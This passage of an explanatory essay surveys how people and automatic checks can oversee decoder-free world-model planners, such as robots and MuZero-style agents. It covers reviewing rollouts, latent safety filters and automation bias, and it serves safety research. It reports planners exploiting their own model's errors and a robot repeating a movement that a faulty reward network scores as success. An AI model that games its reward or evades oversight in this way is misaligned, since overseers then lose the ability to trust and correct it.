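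Latent self-prediction adds nothing readable at this stage, but the list of actions can still be useful. If the actions are movements through space, like those of V-JEPA 2-AC's gripper, a reviewer can veto any path that crosses a forbidden area. The wheeled robot's path would show it driving over the charging cable, but the reviewer would have to work out that this pulls down the laptop.

### Noticing side effects that the reward does not count

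Predicted images are hardest to replace when reviewers don't know in advance what to look for. For example, designers who forgot to mention laptops in the reward will still recognise a falling laptop in a predicted image.

A second rollout can help separate the robot's effects from everything else. The reviewer decodes one rollout of the planned route and another in which the robot stands still. If the laptop falls only in the first, the model predicts that driving causes the fall. This works only if the model is accurate about both cases, and it may have learned little about standing still if the robot rarely does so.

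Predicted rewards and values are a poor substitute for a viewable rollout, since a side effect that the reward ignores shows up only if it later slows the robot or lowers its score. The model may not even represent the event. For example, a value-equivalent model can predict that the vase stays whole when the robot would break it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, distinguishes what is sufficient for the task from what is sufficient for safety. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward and still differ in a fact that the agent needs to choose a safe action.

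Self-prediction makes the latent state more likely to include the laptop's fall, but the reviewer still can't find it there. The predicted distance to a goal picture is a weak clue because it might grow slightly if the laptop ends up on the floor or if the robot just stops a few centimetres short of the door.

### Catching a planner that exploits its model

A planner tends to choose plans that the model overrates. A reviewer who can read the model's predictions may catch this, because a wrong prediction sometimes breaks a rule that anyone familiar with the task knows.

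In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried this with a strategy game called Tug of War. Players buy buildings that produce troops, which march along two lanes to attack the enemy's bases. The agent searched a tree of possible futures much as AlphaZero does, but with a learned model. Its designers had given it readable states, which listed the health of each base, the buildings, and the number of troops in each part of the map. Five people who had built the system or designed the agent spent about four hours looking for mistakes, concentrating on games the agent had lost.

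The team found several errors in the model's predictions. It predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the game doesn't allow, and that the enemy would have a type of troop it had no building to produce. In one search tree, the agent's base was about to fall, but the search continued into an impossible next state and gave the agent some chance of winning. As a result, a losing line of play ranked above one that was arguably better. The team then wrote a script to look for the health error elsewhere, and found it shortly before the defeat in four of six lost games.

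The study had no control group, and the reviewers had inside knowledge of the system. It shows that experts can find such errors in readable states, but not how often other people would.

The team also used values to decide where to look, searching for sudden drops in the predicted chance of winning. MuZero's operator could do the same. Values can also expose an error without a picture. The fastest route to the door earns the robot only 6 points, so if the planner reports a plan worth 8, something is wrong with the model. But if the direct route is blocked and the model predicts 5 points for a route really worth 2, the number looks normal, while a picture might show the robot passing through the desk.

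Self-prediction also lets the operator compare the predicted latent state with the encoded one after each real step. A large difference is a warning that the forecast was wrong, but it doesn't show which part. The warning also comes after the step, when damage may already have occurred.

A viewable rollout doesn't always expose a problem. In *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, Parmar (2026) imagines a robot whose reward network wrongly scores a certain movement as a completed task. The robot repeats the movement, and supervisors may be slow to notice because the rollouts look coherent and the predicted reward is high. A supervisor who checked the rollouts against the task could still see that the movement doesn't complete the task.

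### Explaining a decision after an accident

After the laptop falls, the camera recording shows what happened. An investigator also needs to know what the model predicted, because different causes call for different repairs. Wang and colleagues distinguish several causes: the internal state, predicted dynamics or objective may be wrong, the planner may exploit unsupported predictions, or execution or updating may fail. They warn against automatically blaming the predictive model for a collision. If the operator saved the rollout, decoding it could narrow down the cause.

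| What the decoded forecast shows | Most likely cause | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop falls | The reward ignores laptops | The reward |
| The laptop stays on the desk | The model wrongly predicted what the cable would do, or the decoder filled a gap | The dynamics model, after testing the decoder |
| There is no laptop | The encoder or the decoder leaves it out | Whichever of the two fails a test with real images |

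The predicted rewards are the same in all three cases, so they can't tell the investigator whether the model foresaw the fall.

A model trained by self-prediction gives the investigator more evidence, because its stored prediction can be compared with the latent state the encoder produced after the fall. If the two differ a lot, the dynamics model probably made a mistake. If they are close, either the model predicted the fall or its encoder ignores laptops. Encoding paired photographs, as in the earlier test for decoders, would help distinguish these two explanations.

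Investigators also have time to train a post-hoc decoder if they have the model and the stored states, so designers can make up for a missing display more easily after an accident than before a decision. The decoder won't always work, since accidents are unusual and MuZero's decoder reconstructed unfamiliar situations least accurately.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether decoded images help people explain a failure. The researchers trained DreamerV3 agents to make coffee in a small game world with strange recipes, then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agents failed or worked inefficiently. The 70 participants watched videos of these attempts and saw four snapshots from each. For 37 participants, chosen at random, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent would have needed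 to see to act correctly. A second world model, trained to predict backwards in time, produced these images through a decoder. All participants then picked the cause from 16 combinations of an object and what had happened to it.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a needed object | 86% | 33% |
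| Blocked a needed object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a needed object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The improvement is large, and the group with images took no longer and reported less mental effort. But the images showed a situation that would have suited the agent, while a reviewer who vetoes plans needs to see the consequences of an action. The researchers also deliberately trained the agents to be brittle. No participant received rewards, values or latent states to interpret, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse people would do with a decoder-free model.

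What the operator can see also matters for liability. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), says that responsibility for an accident may depend on whether the operator had enough information to override the system. An operator who approved a plan shown as motor commands and a score of 6 could reasonably argue that they didn't have enough.

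### Would a legible world model be enough?

The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* gives legible world models a much larger role than helping people review rollouts. It argues that being able to read and edit the world model of an artificial general intelligence would be enough to robustly align the system, meaning to make it pursue what people want, even if its plans and values stayed opaque.

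People care about abstract things, such as whether somebody is well, but designers usually have to train an AI on things they can measure, such as sensor readings. If designers could find the abstract concept inside the world model, they could define the goal in terms of it and retrain the AI towards that goal. They could also keep only the world model and either train a new policy on it or write their own search procedure for it. In the robot's case, they would look for whatever represents a broken laptop and penalise it directly.

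The essay also explains why the world model should be the easiest part of an agent to read. Many other parts have to use it, so its contents should follow a consistent format, and anyone who works out that format can read all of it. This reason doesn't apply to goals and habits of thought. The essay adds the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts because those concepts reflect the structure of the world. This is the best case for legibility, because one successful translation would serve every oversight task, including those nobody has thought of yet.

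The evidence from current systems is mixed. Researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the model didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. That suggests language models don't keep all their facts about a city in one place. MuZero may likewise represent the same fact differently in encoded and predicted states.

A more serious difficulty comes from a theorem the essay relies on, which implies that an ideal world model keeps the information that affects the best action. The essay's example is a self-driving car that can ignore planes in the sky. By the same reasoning, a robot that earns points only for reaching the door can ignore the laptop. A perfect translation of its world model would then be legible but would include nothing about the laptop. The essay is about far more general agents, for which almost any fact might become relevant to some plan. That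 is a fair reply for those agents, but it doesn't help with the decoder-free models that exist now.

### Can costs and constraints replace the reviewer?

Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which proposed joint-embedding predictive architectures, offers a different basis for safety. Its agent looks for actions whose predicted states have a low cost. The designers hard-wire one part of the cost so that training can't change it, and the agent learns another part that estimates future costs. In a general form of this idea, a planner can also have strict constraints:

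$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\ \sum_{h=1}^{H} C(\hat z_h)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad g(\hat z_h)\le 0\ \text{ for every } h$$

$C$ is the cost of a predicted state, and $g$ is positive whenever the state breaks a rule, such as that the agent must stay at least a metre away from people. The planner can calculate both from latent states, so the agent doesn't need a decoder.

The best argument for this approach is that a constraint can check every state the planner predicts, including the middle steps that a goal image leaves out, while a person might look at a handful of images. It also works at the planner's speed and isn't subject to fatigue. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* partly agrees, but argues that keeping parts of the latent state readable, so that software can check speed limits and similar rules, isn't enough without methods from control theory or formal verification that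 can prove properties of a system.

But designers can write constraints only for harms they have thought of, and they didn't think of the laptop. Parmar makes the same point about SafeDreamer, an agent that applies safety constraints within its rollouts but depends on people to specify them correctly. The constraint also relies on the model's forecast. Wang and colleagues warn that a planner can report no violations because its model omits the dangerous event. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that a world model often leaves out the operating assumptions and limits that a safety case depends on.

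LeCun's constraint approach also requires people to understand selected parts of the latent state, whereas the essay's proposal would require them to understand all of it. To penalise a broken laptop, somebody has to know which latent states represent one, or train $g$ on labelled examples until it can recognise them. Whether this partial understanding is enough depends on whether designers can list the possible harms in advance. They probably can for a fenced-in robot arm that always handles the same components, but this seems very unlikely for a robot that moves through other people's homes.

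### Was the display worth much in the first place?

Losing the display matters less because nobody could read all of it. Lam's agent considered 20 of its own actions and 10 of its opponent's at the first step, then 5 and 3 at the next, which gives 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 final states for a single decision. Lam and colleagues showed only the best line of play at first and let people open others. Once someone had recognised a type of error, a script could search for it in every tree. They compare reviewing a tree without such guidance to looking for a needle in a haystack. They also note that their method depends on states people can interpret, and that states in a learned latent space are much harder to interpret.

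Images can also omit the object that matters, as when MuZero's decoder left out the ball in Breakout. A reviewer who sees a picture of a falling laptop still has good reason to stop the robot. But after a hundred uneventful approvals, reviewers would find it hard to remember that the display doesn't show every danger, and that the lack of such a picture is a poor reason to let the robot proceed.

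The most troubling objection is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Parmar argues that world models make it worse because a detailed scene of the future seems more authoritative than a simple label. Operators also learn to trust a system from its average performance, so they may trust it most in the rare situations where it fails. He adds that investigators may mistake the model's account of what would have happened for fact after an accident.

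Zhang and colleagues call a related danger the "visual plausibility trap", in which a generated scene looks convincing but doesn't obey the laws of physics. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes how this can make a policy look better in an evaluation than it is, if a generated rollout shows success where the real robot would fail.

Singh and colleagues' results fit this concern. Participants who saw generated images reported more trust, even though every agent they had watched had failed or worked inefficiently. The study didn't test whether they would go on to trust the agents too much. Some of that trust may have been justified, since they understood the failures better.

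But removing the images doesn't remove the bias. A reviewer who sees only a score can still anchor on it, as Green and Chen's participants did, and is less likely to notice that something is wrong. These studies don't show whether reviewers do better with fallible images or with numbers.

### What the 2026 surveys say

Wang and colleagues find a transparency problem in each of the main families of world models. In latent models, information about hazards may be compressed or hard to audit. Value-equivalent models may omit safety-relevant facts, and realistic images may hide errors about causes and physics. Their framework divides a system into six stages, from data to feedback, and treats human oversight as a condition at its boundary instead of a stage.

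*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* is more hopeful. It argues that world models offer a more structured path to transparency than policies that go straight from observations to actions, because world models represent how the environment changes. But it says that turning those representations into predictions people can verify is an unsolved engineering problem. It also argues that better interpretability won't eliminate automation bias, which comes from how people use explanations.

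The evidence about human reviewers is thin. On automation bias, the *Roadmap* cites only Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Parmar's preprint, from a security company, cites the same paper along with research on trust in autonomous systems. His own experiments test attacks on world models and involve no human reviewers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight of AI in general, suggests only that transparency, explanations and information about uncertainty "may be prerequisites" for effective oversight.

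People already judge generated rollouts, but for purposes other than approving plans. In VeoEval, a system that *No Free Checker* describes, a person decides whether a robot policy succeeded in each generated video. For *WorldSimProbe* (2026), three annotators rated 750 generated rollouts from 1 to 5 by comparing each with a reference video from a simulator. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a plan has no reference video, because the events haven't happened yet.

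None of these experiments compares how many harmful plans reviewers stop, or how many safe ones they reject, when they oversee the same agent with and without a viewable rollout. Researchers have argued that losing the rollout makes oversight harder, but they have not yet measured the effect.

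## What can overseers use when there is no rollout to view?

Some overseers can't add a decoder to a decoder-free agent, and others will find that their decoder draws the same picture whether a laptop is on the desk or on the floor. Both groups still have the agent's planned actions and the latent states its model predicts. A person can read the list of actions or replay it in another model that produces images, and software can check the latent states.

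### Reading the planned actions

A list of planned actions is only useful if the agent carries them out, and agents such as MuZero search again before every move, so their plans can change. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) measured how well plans predict behaviour in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

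The experiment used four trained agents. MuZero and Thinker both plan with a learned world model, but Thinker also learns how to search it. DRC, a recurrent network, has no world model, yet it plays better with more time to compute, which suggests that it plans internally. IMPALA has no world model and shows no sign of planning.

For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the next five actions. One version received only the current state and action. Another also received part of the agent's internal computation, which was the most visited rollout for MuZero, all the rollouts for Thinker, and neuron activations for DRC and IMPALA. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

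Trained on 50,000 recorded steps, the network predicted MuZero's actions correctly 40% of the time without the plan and 87% with it. Thinker's plans helped about as much, while the activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately. MuZero's plan therefore predicts its next five actions well, even though MuZero can change the plan at each step.

Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue and tested predictions of whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The blue square has no effect on the game, so, like the laptop, it is irrelevant to the reward. The plans of MuZero and Thinker improved these predictions too, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't, probably because representing the square wouldn't have helped those agents earn reward.

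This experiment doesn't test a decoder-free planner. The researchers gave MuZero a world model that predicts the whole board, and added a loss comparing predicted boards with real ones so that the model would also represent features that don't affect the reward. The prediction network received these boards along with the planned actions. The boards may not have mattered much for predicting actions, since the plan already contains the next five moves, but they could have mattered a great deal for predicting the event.

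A Sokoban player could make up for the missing boards by tracing the moves on the real board. The robot's overseer can't do this so easily, because the plan "forward, forward, forward" is the same whether or not the laptop falls.

Researchers have since found readable plans in an agent with no world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decodes, for each square of a Sokoban board, how the agent plans to move itself and the boxes. These plans often contain mistakes, especially about the agent's own movements, but the agent almost always corrects them later. An overseer who reads a plan too early might therefore stop the agent over a mistake it was about to fix. Chung and colleagues also warn about such false alarms. Even with MuZero's plan, about one forecast in eight was wrong.

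### Replaying the plan in another model

In Go, an overseer can play out the listed moves on a board. The rules act as a perfect simulator, so this works even for a program that never predicts a board.

The robot's room has no such rules. Whether the laptop falls depends on how the cable lies, how heavy the laptop is and how slippery the desk is. Engineers might be able to build a good simulator of a fenced-in factory cell, but they could hardly build one for every home a robot enters. The alternative is a second learned model that produces images, such as Dreamer or one of the video models described earlier. This requires training a model to predict images of the room, the difficult task that the designers of the decoder-free agent chose to avoid.

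The second model can at least be slow, since it only has to replay the chosen plan. A model that takes far too much compute to use for planning could still be practical for checking the result.

A replay shows what the second model predicts, which may differ from what the planner's model predicted. Suppose the planner's model predicts that the cable will slip under the wheels, and the second model predicts that it will catch. The reviewer sees the laptop fall in the replay and stops the robot, but doesn't learn that the planner's model failed to predict the fall.

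This independence can be an advantage when overseers are deciding whether to veto a plan. A planner tends to pick plans that its own model overrates, but the second model's errors didn't affect the choice. If the two models make unrelated mistakes, the second is as likely to underrate the chosen plan as to overrate it. However, models trained on the same recordings will probably share some mistakes. If no recording shows a cable catching on a wheel, for example, both may mispredict it. A replay is also much less useful after an accident, because it can't show an investigator whether the planner's model predicted the fall, and so whether to repair the model or the reward.

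Chung and colleagues tested a version of this method on DRC and IMPALA. They trained a separate world model to predict the Sokoban board, let each agent play five steps inside it, and gave the result to the prediction network. The network's forecasts of both actions and events were then better than those based on MuZero's or Thinker's own plans. But the learned model was almost identical to the real game, so the test was closer to replaying moves in Go than to predicting a room.

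They then made the world models worse by shrinking the network, randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions, or displaying the player up to one step away from its true position. Action forecasts based on simulation generally suffered more than those based on a planner's own plan, since an agent may respond to strange simulated boards in ways it never would in the real game. For event forecasts, neither method was consistently better.

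In one example, the small model's pictures showed a box moving through a wall, which a reviewer would notice. The blue square also disappeared, which a reviewer could easily miss. A second model with too little capacity may therefore leave out the laptop, just as the planner's model did.

Unlike replaying a fixed list of actions, letting the agent choose its actions inside the second model shows how it would change its plan along the way. A planner would have to run a new search at every simulated step, which Chung and colleagues didn't attempt. The second model also has to produce whatever the agent takes as input, and they doubt that this is practical for a self-driving car's camera images.

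### How small can an evaluator's model be?

Detailed simulations take a lot of computation, so it matters how far an evaluator can simplify the second model. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies this question mathematically. The title refers to the philosophers' brain in a vat, which can't tell whether its experiences come from the world or from a computer. Likewise, an agent can't tell two world models apart if, for every sequence of actions, they agree on the probability of every sequence of outcomes. The evaluator can therefore use whichever of these models is most convenient.

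In their framework, a model has a number of hidden world states and calculates the probability of the outcomes $y_0,\dots,y_t$, given the actions $a_0,\dots,a_t$, as

$$p(y_0,\dots,y_t\mid a_0,\dots,a_t)=\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}\,T^{(y_t\mid a_t)}\cdots T^{(y_0\mid a_0)}\,\mathbf{p}$$

The vector $\mathbf{p}$ lists the starting probability of each world state. Each matrix $T$ updates these numbers for one action and its outcome, and the row of ones, $\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}$, adds up the result.

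An evaluator can shrink the model by merging world states that behave identically. This doesn't always produce the smallest model, and Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding the smallest one that uses ordinary probabilities. But if the numbers in $\mathbf{p}$ and $T$ are allowed to be negative, practical algorithms can always find the smallest model.

Nobody can run the most compressed world models as simulations. For example, such a model might assign 0.7, 0.5 and −0.2 to its three world states. These numbers add up to 1, and the model still gives the right probability for every sequence of outcomes. But to simulate one possible course of events, an evaluator has to draw a world state at random, and no state can be drawn with a probability of −0.2. The model therefore contains no sequence of world states that a person could inspect. Rosas and colleagues describe this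 trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. An evaluator who wants to watch a plan unfold needs a larger model with ordinary probabilities.

They also consider models that run backwards, from a bad outcome to the states that probably led to it, which could help investigators after an accident. Some models can't run backwards and still reproduce the same behaviour. For those, investigators can use the recorded actions and outcomes to calculate how likely each earlier world state was.

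This theory covers exact models and includes no experiments on learned ones. It counts only the agent's observations and rewards as outcomes. A laptop in the camera's view would therefore stay in the model, unlike in a value-equivalent one, but damage that no sensor ever registers could disappear. An evaluator who cares about such damage would have to add it to the list of outcomes.

### Checking latent states automatically

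An overseer can also train software to recognise dangerous latent states without making them readable. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) call their version a latent safety filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. It requires a world model and images that people or software have labelled as safe or failed.

The first step is to train a classifier $\ell$ on the encoded images, so that $\ell(z)$ is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures. This recognises a laptop on the floor, but by then it's too late. The filter also has to recognise states in which the laptop is still on the desk and nothing the robot does can save it. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, finds these states by calculating

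$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}$$

where $f$ is the learned dynamics. $V(z)$ is the worst safety score that the robot will encounter from $z$ onwards if it does its best to avoid failure.

Suppose $\ell$ is 1 while the laptop is on the desk and −1 once it has fallen. If the robot is moving fast with the cable around its wheel, $\ell$ is still 1, but every action leads to a fall. $V$ is therefore the smaller of 1 and −1, which is −1. A moment earlier the robot could still have braked, so $V$ was 1.

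Calculating $V$ exactly is impossible for latent states with hundreds of numbers or more, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate it with reinforcement learning inside the world model's rollouts. This also produces a safety policy, which picks the action that keeps $V$ as high as possible. Neither the training nor the check before each action requires a decoder. Before the robot acts, the world model predicts the next latent state. If $V$ is above a small threshold there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

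They first tested the filter on a simulated car for which they could calculate the right answers. It avoided an obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting points where escape was possible, while a filter that knew the car's true position did so from 246. When they trained the world model only on recordings of driving straight and turning left, the filter classed a position as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right.

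In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The base agent was DreamerV3, whose reward already included a penalty for knocking over blocks. The table compares this agent with the latent safety filter and with SQRL, an earlier method that estimates the risk of failure, across 50 runs each.

| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Neither |
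|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, lenient setting | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, strict setting | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The most relevant test used a real robot arm and DINO-WM, a world model trained without reconstruction. The arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data contained 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations with spills, and the researchers labelled the failures by hand. A policy trained on bad demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4, and in 3 of those it dropped a single sweet. A well-trained policy dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't worsen its performance.

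The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder captured the similarity between the bags, but the dynamics model had never learned how a stiffer bag moves. Errors in the world model carry over into $V$, and the researchers offer no formal guarantee of safety. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, which compares recent predictions with the encoded states that followed and uses the errors to set the width of a range of possible latent states. The filter then relies on the lowest value of $V$ in that range, so it is more cautious when the model has been predicting badly.

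### Checking a whole plan

The filter in these robot tests checks one step ahead and relies on $V$ for everything after that. *Risk-Triggered Search* (Deng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the predicted states along a whole plan. The method works on INTACT, a decoder-free agent built on LeWorldModel, and leaves the agent's encoder, dynamics and policy frozen. INTACT plans towards a goal picture, so, as described earlier, nothing penalises harm on the way to the goal.

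The researchers train a small network to estimate the risk of each part of a plan from the predicted latent states and the actions. The labels come from a simulator, which records when the agent enters a forbidden zone or drives into a wall. The network trains on predicted states, including their errors, because it will receive predicted states when it checks plans. If no part of the plan exceeds the risk threshold, the agent carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, a search tries several hundred alternatives and, from those that pass the check, picks the one closest to the original.

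"Closest" needs careful definition. Suppose the agent is heading straight for a wall at speed 1. By ordinary squared distance, stopping differs from the original action by 1 and moving sideways at half speed by 1.25, so the agent stops and never reaches its goal. Deng and colleagues add a penalty for changing speed. With the penalty, the total is 2 for stopping and 1.5 for moving sideways, so the agent goes around.

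One experiment tested whether latent rollouts reveal danger by giving networks of equal size different information about plans that start from the same image. It measured how often each network ranked a dangerous plan as more dangerous than a safe one. With only the current latent state, the network was right 50% of the time, which is chance, since all the plans share that state. Adding the list of actions raised this to 55% in a two-room navigation task and 53% in a task with a two-part arm. With the predicted latent states, it was 79% in both tasks. So the rollout, which no person could have read, contained information about danger that a small network could hardly get from the action list.

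The next table shows how often the agent reached its goal without a violation and how often it committed a violation, with and without the check.

| Task | Safe arrivals, without → with | Violations, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 75.5% → 88.2% | 21.5% → 2.3% |
| Two-part arm | 8.5% → 50.2% | 84.5% → 37.8% |
| Unfamiliar mazes | 50.0% → 77.3% | 50.0% → 8.6% |
| Moving a cube | 97.5% → 97.9% | 2.3% → 1.1% |
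| Push-T | 75.6% → 75.7% | 16.5% → 15.4% |

The gains are large in the first three tasks and almost absent in the last two, where the agent has to touch objects. In the cube task, retraining the agent on the risk labels worked better, with 99.0% safe arrivals. The arm still broke the rules in more than a third of its runs. All five tasks were simulations.

In the mazes, the latent states also lacked some of the information the check needed. In development tests, the rate of safe arrivals was 53% when the check used the latent states alone. It rose to 78% when the researchers added a map of dangerous areas, which another network drew from the camera image.

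### What an automatic check can miss

No check can find a danger that the latent state leaves out. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. When the world model had only ordinary camera images, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. When the model also had infrared images, the filter succeeded every time.

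In another of their tests, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera images could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. For over half of the movements that led to a spill, the camera-only model had predicted a probability of failure below 20%. With a touch sensor added, the model made this mistake only once. Overseers can also train a probe to detect a single fact, but accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a probe works. A probe on the camera images classified overheating correctly 87% of the time but removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about it.

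If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent state, a filter must either allow both or block both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe steps would be blocked along with the dangerous ones. It sorts recorded steps into groups with similar latent states and actions, then calculates the share of safe steps that fall into a group with at least one failure. If 150 of 1,000 safe steps do, a filter that makes one decision per group must block at least 15% of safe steps to catch every recorded failure.

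Real filters make finer distinctions, and an overseer can choose how many missed failures to tolerate. Suppose a filter gives each of 99 recorded failures a danger score, and the overseer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. A new failure then has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold, provided it comes from the same kind of situations as the recorded ones. This holds even for a bad filter, but a bad one will usually block many more safe actions.

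Mootz and colleagues compared three places to use the safety labels: in a classifier on top of the frozen world model, in the training of the world model itself, and in a separate encoder that works directly from the observations. In a visual navigation task, the separate encoder rejected the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. Overseers who receive a finished decoder-free model can therefore leave it unchanged and still check for things its encoder leaves out, as long as the robot's sensors pick them up.

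Like the constraints discussed earlier, these checks cover only failures that someone has thought of and, in this case, labelled. *AnySafe* (2025) makes it easier to add a failure later. During training, it treats any image in the world model's data as a possible failure, so a user can specify a new one with a single picture while the robot is in use. The owner of the laptop could show the robot a picture of a laptop on the floor, but would first have to notice the hanging cable. The world model would also need to have learned that pulling the cable brings the laptop down. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a filter protects only against outcomes its world model can predict, so the training data must include some accidents.
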